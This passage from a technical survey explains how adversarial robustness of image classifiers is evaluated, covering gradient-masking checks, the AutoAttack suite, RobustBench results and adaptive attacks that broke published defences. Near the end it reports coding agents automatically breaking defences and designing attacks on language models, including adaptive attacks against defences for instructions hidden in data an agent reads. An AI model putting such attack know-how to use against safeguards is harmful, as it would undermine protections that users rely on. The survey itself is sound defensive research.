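| A larger budget does not increase the success rate | The larger ball contains every image in the smaller one |

Two of these checks require only PGD at several budgets, so they take far less computation than SPSA. They would have raised suspicion about the Laplacian random feature classifier, whose accuracy under PGD fell only from 87.2% to 83.6% as the budget rose from 1/255 to 12/255. They would also have exposed the masking in the ballot networks.

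A warning sign shows that the attack is working badly, but the cause may be the attack's settings rather than the network. On the cybersecurity data described in the section on PGD, the one-step FGSM did more damage than PGD until the testers gave PGD longer steps. So when a warning sign appears, testers should first try other attack settings.

The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list of signs might not cover every case of masking. They thought adversarial training did not obfuscate gradients, partly because Mądry and colleagues had run all five checks, but also because Athalye's team had failed to disprove the original results with its own attacks.

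Parametric noise injection shows why that caution was necessary. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns the strength of the noise during training. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a counterexample, because it showed none of the five signs even though the robustness it seemed to add came mainly from obfuscated gradients.

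The defence probably passed because its gradients were noisy but still useful. PGD with noisy gradients can still do better than a single step or random sampling, and can still break more images as the budget grows. The checks detect results in the wrong order, and a moderate loss of strength doesn't change the order. Comparing PGD with SPSA probably wouldn't have helped either, because noise in the scores usually weakens SPSA more than it weakens PGD. For a random network, the tester has to average the gradients regardless of the other checks' results.

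Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use such checks, but often only some of them. Yadav and colleagues relied mainly on the comparison with SPSA. *MemLoss* varied the attack's settings and its loss. Friedewald and colleagues came closest to a full checklist, with four checks on each trained model:

- PGD with a very large budget must fool the model.
- SPSA must not reach a higher loss than PGD.
- PGD must reach a higher loss than a random change.
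- The reported loss must not fall as the budget grows.

All 50 sets of checks passed, but each set covered only one input, and ten reused results from an identical model. If masking affected a tenth of a model's inputs, a check on one input chosen at random would miss it nine times out of ten.

The last check could hardly have failed, because at each budget Friedewald and colleagues kept the best attack found at any smaller budget, so the reported loss could not fall. They also recorded separate PGD runs without carrying results over, and in 5 of the 40 distinct cases the loss fell at some point as the budget grew. In those cases, PGD had missed a stronger attack that it had already found at a smaller budget. They disclose this and say that passing the checks is not evidence of worst-case robustness.

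## From two attacks to a suite

A tester who runs PGD and SPSA on the same images, and counts an image as broken if either attack succeeds, already has a small attack suite. Adding an attack can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, so a suite's estimate is at least as close to the true worst-case accuracy as its strongest attack's. Choosing the attacks and their settings is difficult. Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for this in 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow them could overestimate robustness. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that uses the same settings for every network.

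### What AutoAttack runs

Two members of the suite are versions of APGD, the form of PGD that sets its own step size. One version raises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a DLR loss aimed at one particular wrong class *t*:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The numerator uses only the logits of the correct class and the target class. The denominator includes both the third- and fourth-highest logits. If it included only the third, the loss for an attack targeting the third-ranked class would be exactly −1 while the network classified the input correctly, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

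AutoAttack runs this version nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. MultiTargeted, described in the previous section, takes the same approach. Croce and Hein compared the nine targeted runs with five ordinary runs from random starts, using 36 networks for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes). The targeted runs reduced accuracy further on 35 of the networks, by up to 12.5 points, but they also used nearly twice as many steps.

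The other two members are FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs only output scores. The table counts forward and backward passes equally.

| Attack | Runs | Length of each run | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 | 100 steps | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 | 100 steps | about 2,700 |
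| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

That makes about 9,700 passes for an image that survives every attack. At the earlier assumed rate of 10,000 images a second, 1,000 such images would take about 16 minutes, compared with four seconds for 20-step PGD and nearly 23 hours for SPSA. A tester can save time by dropping each image as soon as one attack succeeds on it.

### How FAB works

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, whereas PGD looks for any error inside a ball of fixed size. FAB follows the decision boundary while staying close to the original image, as Croce and Hein (2019) describe in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

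At each step FAB treats the network as linear around the current image. The boundary between the correct class and class *t* is then flat. If no pixel runs into the limits of its range, the distance to the boundary in the ℓ∞ norm is

$$d = \frac{|z_y - z_t|}{\sum_i \left|\dfrac{\partial (z_y - z_t)}{\partial x_i}\right|}$$

Suppose the two-pixel image at (0.50, 0.50) has a margin of 0.042, and the margin's gradient is (−2, 0.1). The distance is 0.042/2.1, or 0.02, so FAB expects to reach the boundary at (0.52, 0.48). In a linear network it would be right, and the search would be over. Real networks are curved, so FAB repeats the estimate:

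1. Find the point on the estimated boundary that is nearest to the current image, and the point that is nearest to the original image.
2. Move to a weighted average of these two points, then slightly further, to get across the real boundary.
3. If the network now gets the image wrong, record the image if it is the closest error so far, and go a tenth of the way back towards the original.

After the last step, FAB uses three forward passes to search the line between its best adversarial image and the original for a misclassified image even closer to the original. DeepFool, an earlier attack, also moves towards the estimated decision boundary, but its steps aren't biased towards the original image, so it usually changes the image more than necessary.

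One FAB run gives a robust accuracy for every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each ε. If the closest misclassified input FAB finds is 0.02 from the original image, the image counts as broken at ε = 0.03 but not at ε = 0.01. FAB also has no step size to tune. Its distance estimate, like the DLR loss, doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so overconfident networks don't stop it the way they stop PGD on cross-entropy.

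But FAB still needs a gradient that gives useful information about the decision boundary. On the *k*-winners-take-all network, it failed on every image. It also works poorly on randomised networks, because it stops so close to the boundary that a small random variation can undo the misclassification.

### How Square Attack works

Square Attack doesn't compute or estimate a gradient. It changes part of the image at random, checks the margin, and keeps the change if the margin fell. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel moves up or down by the full ε, at random. The attack then repeats four steps:

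1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random, and shift the whole square by that amount from the original image.
3. Query the network once.
4. Keep the new square if the margin is lower than before, and otherwise restore the old pixels.

Nearly every pixel is therefore at one edge of its allowed range throughout the search, which is where successful ℓ∞ attacks usually end up. The squares shrink over time, much as APGD's steps do. On a 224 by 224 image with 10,000 queries, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and the last are 3.

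The shape matters because many image networks begin with convolutional filters, each of which processes one small patch at a time. A change influences a filter most when it covers the whole patch. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 different 3 by 3 patches. A 3 by 12 rectangle with the same number of pixels contains only 10, and 36 scattered pixels usually contain none.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an undefended ImageNet network at ε = 0.05. Changing scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401 queries on average. Changing squares with a random sign for every pixel took 153, and using one sign per colour channel in each square took 73. The striped start also helped, as the same attack took 91 queries when it started from random noise. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images the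 attack broke.

### Why Square Attack took SPSA's place

SPSA at the published settings uses 8,192 evaluations for one step, more than AutoAttack allows for Square Attack's entire run. Attacks in an automatic suite also need to work without tuning, and Square Attack has only one main setting, the size of the first squares.

Square Attack can also get past masked gradients with little computation. It cut the accuracy of the MNIST network with "logit squeezing" to 2.6% in one run of up to 20,000 queries, while PGD needed 10,000 starts to cut it to 5.0%. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that finite-difference attacks can also fail on such networks. SPSA's two shifted images differ by only 0.02 per pixel at the usual δ, so both may land on a flat stretch of the loss. Square Attack, by comparison, moves pixels by about 0.06 at a time at ε = 8/255.

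In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network as a defence and tested it with both Square Attack and SPSA. It kept 53.62% accuracy under Square Attack and 56.59% under SPSA. They then used Square Attack as the only gradient-free test for all the other defences in the paper.

The three-point gap is weak evidence about SPSA at full strength, because the test used only 128 samples per step, a sixty-fourth of the published batch. If each sample is a pair of evaluations, the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the true one. A full-size run might have matched Square Attack, but few testers would run it when Square Attack already does better than a practical SPSA run, with a much shorter search. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 47.30%, so neither gradient-free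 attack was close to the best available.

SPSA remains useful when the input has no neighbouring pixels to group into squares. The power-grid classifier that Friedewald and colleagues tested, for example, takes ten numbers as input. SPSA is also a more direct check on PGD, because both attacks increase the same loss gradually and differ mainly in how they obtain the gradient. Yadav and colleagues used it for this purpose in 2026.

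### The test of 49 networks

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers. The measured accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for 8. The largest drop was on an MNIST network, from a reported 64.25% to 0%.

The one exception was a CIFAR-10 network for which AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one. The published figure came from running PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Some of the small drops on other networks may be due to sampling, because several papers had used only part of the test set, but sampling can't explain drops of 30 points.

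The suite's attacks performed quite differently on these six networks. Every network is for CIFAR-10 except the one marked MNIST, and Wang and Zhang's is from 2019.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
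| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, MNIST | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% |

On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the results of all three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other. On the network of Pang and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack fails almost completely, as described in the section on PGD, while the other two gradient attacks break every image. Using several attacks helps less on Wang and Zhang's network, where FAB is the best single attack but the others break another 1.84% of images that FAB misses.

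Square Attack was the strongest attack in the suite on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied for strongest on the ninth, where it and another attack both reduced accuracy to 0%, but it was usually the weakest on CIFAR-10.

Each member's worst result, measured against the best single attack on the same network, is a fair guide to how far one could trust it alone:

| Attack | Largest shortfall | Network |
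|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.5 points | Pang and colleagues |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 11.9 points | Xiao and colleagues |
| FAB | 58.8 points | Xiao and colleagues |
| Square Attack | 70.9 points | Chan and colleagues |

On 35 of 46 of these networks, adding the other three attacks to targeted APGD lowered accuracy by less than one further percentage point. A tester short of time could therefore run targeted APGD alone and usually get nearly the same result, but nobody knows beforehand whether a new defence will be one of the exceptions.

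### Why near-copies of PGD add little

An extra attack helps only if it breaks images that the others miss. Attacks that follow the gradient of the same loss tend to fail on the same images. For example, if the cross-entropy gradient has rounded to zero, FGSM, PGD with 20 steps and PGD with 1,000 steps all get a zero gradient, so running all three is no better than running any one of them.

Sriramanan and colleagues compared attacks on ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks whose gradients had not vanished, running each attack for 100 steps. Replacing PGD with APGD, while keeping the cross-entropy loss, lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average. Replacing PGD with their own attack, GAMA, lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

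GAMA still takes PGD steps, but to increase a different loss. This loss rewards lowering the margin between class probabilities and, for the first 25 steps, moving the whole set of probabilities away from those of the clean image. The second reward fades to zero over those steps and is meant to keep the search from settling too early on the wrong class. GAMA also starts differently and shrinks its steps, so the loss may not account for all of the 3.3 points.

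On an MNIST network trained with single-step attacks, PGD with 500 steps left accuracy at 91.4%, and GAMA, which uses a better loss, left it at 87.3%, but Square Attack reduced it to 79.7%.

Defence papers still report several attacks closely related to PGD. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and a margin-loss attack, alongside AutoAttack. The shorter attacks make comparison with older papers easier, but they add almost no evidence of robustness when AutoAttack results are also reported.

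### Different kinds of change

AutoAttack's four attacks use different search methods, but they all search the same ball around the input. So a network can withstand all four in the ℓ∞ norm and still fail against small changes of another kind.

For example, Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST networks to resist changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked such networks within an ℓ2 distance of 2.5, which is enough to turn six pixels from black to white. Square Attack cut accuracy to 2.4% in a single run, while PGD cut it only to 69.2% with one start and 36.0% with 100. A tester using PGD alone would have thought that the robustness partly carried over to the ℓ2 norm.

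Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, or blurring it, can also change many pixel values by much more than a typical ε while leaving the content obvious to a person. Such an image lies outside the ℓ∞ ball, so no search of the ball will find it.

Some benchmarks therefore combine several kinds of change. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench (Dai et al., 2023), which tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these 180 combinations, the models did worse than random guessing, even where training had improved their average. The worst case depends heavily on the greatest strength the benchmark includes, because any classifier fails when the attack is strong enough. The gap between average and worst case is therefore more informative when the strengths are moderate.

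*Auto-ART* also reports that, in its own test of leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms, average accuracy was 23.5 points higher than worst-case accuracy. An average can hide a norm under which the network has almost no protection. If the attacker can choose the norm, the worst-case figure is the relevant one.

### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard created to track real progress in robustness, after thousands of papers had left it unclear which defences worked. It ranks networks separately for ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes and common corruptions such as noise and blur. Corruption tests don't require an attacker, but their results can still depend on small details. In May 2022 the maintainers removed an unnecessary resizing step from the ImageNet corruption test, and the top two entries changed places.

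According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026. The leaderboard also accounts for stronger attacks. A copy of its table in *Initial Query*, a data-extraction exercise on Nicholas Carlini's website, has separate columns for accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and another that marks networks for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

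Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models in its four main tracks:

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The averages include many old models, so the best scores are a better measure of progress. In the 2020 test, the best CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 kept 59.53% accuracy. The top entry in the copied table, from 2023, kept 71.07%. The highest score in Bunzel's count is 75.28%, for a network called MeanSparse. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* instead lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the two papers consulted the leaderboard at different times.

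A rise of nearly 16 points under the same suite is real progress against those attacks. But about a quarter of the test images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, are still misclassified, either without an attack or after a change of 8 brightness levels. MeanSparse also classifies only 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel's main complaint is that robustness papers rarely report this gap in clean accuracy, though differences in network design account for part of it.

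Researchers often trim the suite to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, which it found much less effective than the other attacks on its networks, and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images. Its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four attacks, but on 1,024 images. At 50% accuracy, that sample gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the gaps between many neighbouring leaderboard entries.

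### Propose with the gradient, accept with the loss

Most of a suite's running time goes to attacks that fail. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines whether one attack could replace several. It studies an attacker who may change only a few pixels but can set them to any value. The standard test for this setting is the sparse-AutoAttack suite, which contains Sparse-RS, a random search derived from Square Attack, and two forms of PGD.

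PGD is weak here because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and moving a pixel from black to white is a large one. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the correlation between the change in margin predicted by the gradient and the actual change was only 0.10 to 0.28. PGD takes each step without checking whether it helps. Sparse-RS checks the loss before accepting a change, but it chooses pixels without using the gradient.

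The new attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), combines the two. It keeps a set of changed pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them:

1. Use the gradient to predict how much each unchanged pixel could lower the margin, and how much each changed pixel is contributing.
2. Draw new pixels at random, with a mild preference for those with high predictions, and set each colour channel to its minimum or maximum according to the gradient's sign.
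3. Draw the same number of old pixels to restore, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
4. Compute the real margin, and keep the swap only if the margin fell.
5. If it did not fall, avoid proposing the same pixels again until a swap succeeds or too few untried pixels remain.

The preference for new pixels is mild because the top of the ranking is often wrong. A pixel whose prediction is one standard deviation above average is about 1.3 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. The factor is about 2.7 for the pixels to restore, where the ranking is often more reliable.

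With the acceptance rule, a misleading gradient wastes queries but cannot push the search to a worse image. This rule had by far the largest effect of any part of the design. When GRS accepted every swap, it left 9 to 29 percentage points more images unbroken.

GRS matched or beat the best single member of the suite on 17 of 18 main settings, and it beat the whole suite by a statistically significant margin on 8. The table gives the accuracy under attack of three networks, including one on which GRS did worse than the suite. The first network was trained against sparse PGD and the third against ℓ2 attacks.

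| Network and limit | Better form of PGD | Sparse-RS | Suite | GRS | Suite and GRS together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sparse training, 20 pixels | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT, 50 pixels | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training, 20 pixels | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |

GRS was also 3.7 to 5 times faster on CIFAR-10 than running every attack in the suite on every image. The advantage would be smaller in normal use, because the suite skips images on which an earlier attack has succeeded.

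The last column is a good reason to keep the suite when time allows. Over all the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS broke 455 images that the suite missed, and the suite broke 263 that GRS missed. GRS also needs gradients, so it can't replace a gradient-free attack when gradients are unavailable, and the paper tests it only on changes to a few pixels. It remains open whether the same combination would beat AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ ball, where each pixel moves only a little and gradients are more reliable.

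## What a fixed suite still misses

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, so it can miss adversarial examples that an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, would find. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding the network's scores stops PGD and adding noise to them stops SPSA, but neither makes the network robust.

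### Thirteen published defences

Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the defences had also become more robust, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen that worked in different ways, all from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. They cut the accuracy of every one well below the published figure, although most of the thirteen papers had already included adaptive attacks. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

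Tramèr and colleagues needed only existing techniques to defeat thirteen defences: PGD, BPDA, gradient averaging and gradient-free attacks. The hard part was deciding what to attack and which loss to use. They sorted their changes to the attacks into six types, none of which fitted every defence. The most common, attacking the whole defence at once, applied to only seven of the thirteen.

Several of the original tests reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its designers attacked it with PGD using BPDA, the SPSA attack of Uesato and colleagues, and the label-only Boundary Attack. An adversarially trained version kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. But ME-Net's randomness weakens SPSA and the Boundary Attack, and the designers' PGD did not average its gradients.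 When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 32%. The same network design keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so ME-Net probably made it less robust.

### Removing a faulty layer

A 2019 defence by Verma and Swami trains a group of classifiers that each answer a yes-or-no question about the image. Each class has its own pattern of answers, and the defence predicts the class whose pattern is closest to the classifiers' answers. A few wrong answers should therefore leave the prediction unchanged, much as an error-correcting code can recover a message despite a few flipped bits.

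Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot be the network's true robustness, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Yet they took the drop in accuracy at large ε as evidence that their network did not mask its gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code, which passed each classifier's raw output through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and then took the logarithm. When the raw output is above about 17, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. PGD then gets a zero gradient and SPSA may measure no difference, as on the ballot networks.

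Removing the sigmoid and the logarithm from the attacked function and switching to the margin loss cut accuracy to below 20%. The next attack aimed PGD at each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts for each, and kept any adversarial example found at any point during the attack. This cut accuracy to under 5%.

### Losses that even a perfect search cannot use

In the cases above, the attack failed because it maximized a reasonable loss poorly, but an attack can also fail when it maximizes its loss perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss **consistent** if a higher value always means a more successful attack. With an inconsistent loss, the image with the highest loss in the ball may be one that the network classifies correctly, even though the ball contains adversarial examples.

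They found such a loss in the tests of a 2020 defence by Yin and colleagues, which they had at first expected to survive. One version has a separate detector for each class. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes:

$$L(x',y)=\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x')$$

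Here $h_i$ is the score from the detector for class *i*. The table shows invented scores for three images in the ball around a picture of a frog, with a threshold of 1. All the other detectors give lower scores.

| Image | "Frog" score | "Cat" score | Designers' loss | "Cat" minus "frog" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | −2 | −2 | −5 | Frog |
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 | Frog |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Cat |

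Suppose image A has the highest loss but the defence still correctly answers "frog", while image B has a lower loss and fools the defence. A perfect optimiser would return A and miss B. More steps for PGD or more random vectors for SPSA would only bring the search closer to A. Comparing the two attacks image by image would not reveal the problem either, because both could reach the same loss on every image and miss the same failures.

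Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss so that it first raised the score of one wrong class *t* relative to the highest other score. Once *t* was clearly in the lead, they raised its score alone to get it past the threshold, which rejects 5% of clean images. Repeating this for every wrong class, with 100 PGD steps each, cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Another version of the defence predicts a class with an ordinary classifier, then runs only the detector for that class. The designers' attack first made the classifier predict a wrong class, then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector scored highest, even if the defence would not run that detector. Aiming both stages at the same class cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

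An inconsistent loss can still work. The EMPIR defence takes a majority vote among three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. That loss is inconsistent because one very confident network can raise the average while the other two still vote for the correct class. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, so they didn't look for a better loss.

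### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and collects predictions from several layers of one network. It combines these predictions using a rule called CrossMax, which subtracts each layer's top score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. CrossMax then keeps the third-highest result for each class.

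The defence looked promising for reasons besides its score under AutoAttack. When an attacker started from a blank image and pushed it towards "cat", the result had recognisable cat-like features, as often happens with robust networks. This suggested that the defence's gradients were not masked. However, ME-Net had shown similar behaviour and was not very robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that two existing tests would have exposed the problem. The simpler one plots the loss on a small slice of the ball, and the plotted surface was covered in large spikes. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many of them removed the large spikes but left small ones.

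The other test, by Zimmermann and colleagues, checks the attack instead of the defence. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. If the attack then fails on an image, it must be at fault. The original attack passed this test only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. Each row adds to the attack in the row above, except that PGD replaces AutoAttack. All attacks used ε = 8/255.

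| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Margin loss, more averaging and other settings | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average made the biggest difference on CIFAR-10. CrossMax uses only a few of the layers' scores at any moment, so its gradient carries no information about the rest, while the average uses all the scores. The attackers computed their images on the version with the average and then tested them on the real defence, so the table counts only images that fooled it.

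These results come from only 100 images, so their standard errors are about 3 to 5 percentage points. The total drops in accuracy are much larger, at 50 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. The network is still more accurate than an undefended one, which would classify almost no images correctly at this perturbation budget.

### Wrong gradients through diffusion

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps, to try to remove the attacker's change too. PGD needs a gradient through every step to attack the whole system, but ordinary backpropagation through all of them runs out of memory. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), the original test of DiffPure, a leading defence of this kind, approximated the gradient with a numerical technique called the adjoint method. The 2023 paper instead backpropagated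 through a shortened process with steps five times as long.

Researchers later judged the adjoint method a flawed basis for an attack. *ADBM* (2024) retested DiffPure with improved attacks and found 42% to 49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, depending on how much noise the defence added. AutoAttack was not a safe substitute for the adjoint method. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that DiffPure's designers sometimes found AutoAttack's version for randomised networks weaker than the standard one.

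An attacker can compute the exact gradient through a diffusion purifier by storing only the image after each step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examined earlier programs that used this method and found faults in all of them. Some averaged too few random samples. In others, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some purifiers also use the original image to guide each step, and the programs left out the gradient through this guidance.

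With these faults corrected, AutoAttack did considerably better than earlier attacks, including ones researchers had designed for diffusion purification. The special features of those attacks had made them weaker. So a standard attack can be the right choice even for an unusual defence, if the tester first computes the gradient correctly.

Kassis and colleagues also objected to how researchers counted successes. Purification is random, but most tests purified the final image only once. Suppose an attacked image fools the system on 20% of tries. A single test will usually count it as a failure, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out this risk in *DiffHammer* and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed. But according to Kassis and colleagues, DiffHammer's code computed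 the gradients badly.

Correcting both problems brought robustness below 17.19%. This figure is not comparable with the 42% to 49% above if those tests purified each image only once. How many attempts a test should allow depends on the application, since a login system may block someone after ten attempts but a spammer can keep trying.

Kassis and colleagues then tried a stronger defence that purifies the image several times and takes a majority vote. It kept some robustness against ordinary attacks within a norm limit but failed against smooth, low-frequency patterns that change neighbouring pixels together. They adapted this idea from attacks on image watermarks.

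### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could test every defence properly and that people had to design adaptive attacks by hand. Their argument holds for any fixed program, since a defender can build a defence that the program can't handle. It is much weaker for an AI agent that can read a new defence's code and write an attack for it. They broke all thirteen defences they studied with known techniques, so such an agent might not need to invent new ones.

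Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether an agent could break 75 implementations of image defences. They took 51 from the code of real research projects and 24 from a Google course, which had rewritten published defences to be easy to analyse. The agent got the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

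An agent worked through four tasks: running the defence, making it differentiable, attacking it with FGSM, and extending that attack to PGD. In March 2025, the agent broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones when using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% of the course defences and 21% of the real ones.

Most of the failures on real defences came before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and got FGSM working on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. The agents also had trouble with the part Tramèr and colleagues considered hard, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right repair when a defence had misleading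 gradients.

Scores rose within months. In the final version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course defences and 30% of the real ones. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Even a perfect attacker would probably score below 100%, because some of the defences may be robust. For instance, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would not count as broken.

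Neither the paper nor its public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, has scores for models from 2026. The 2025 scores are now a poor guide to what agents can do. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, and many of the recorded failures were ordinary programming problems, so current models would very likely do much better.

Results on language models also suggest that agents can design attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents working without human help produced attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones, though they did much worse without a library of earlier methods to build on. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against instructions hidden in the data that an AI agent reads, and its automated adaptive attack succeeded against four of the five defences that had withstood fixed attacks.

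These tasks suit automation because a program can check every success, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep what works without anyone judging its reasoning. The 2020 claim that people must design adaptive attacks by hand looks out of date, though it still holds for fixed suites. Nobody has yet shown that an agent can break new image defences as reliably and as well as an expert team.

### Standard suites and tailored attacks

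A standard suite prevents many simple mistakes. One of the thirteen defences, an ensemble by Pang and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 48% at ε = 0.01 under attacks that took only ten steps of ε/10. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. APGD would probably have found most of these adversarial examples without being adapted to the defence.

Another of the thirteen papers, by Hu and colleagues, used its own version of PGD, which had a problem that a tested library would have avoided. It moved each pixel by the raw gradient instead of the gradient's sign. The gradient of cross-entropy can be as small as 10<sup>−5</sup> when a network is confident, so the attack barely changed the images. It succeeded on 8.5% of them, compared with more than 32% when it used the margin loss.

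Tailored attacks can also contain errors that make a defence look worse than it is. In the first version of their attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Zhang and colleagues ran several stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's result, so the final changes could be ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the team corrected its results. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program that uses only the original defence and data.

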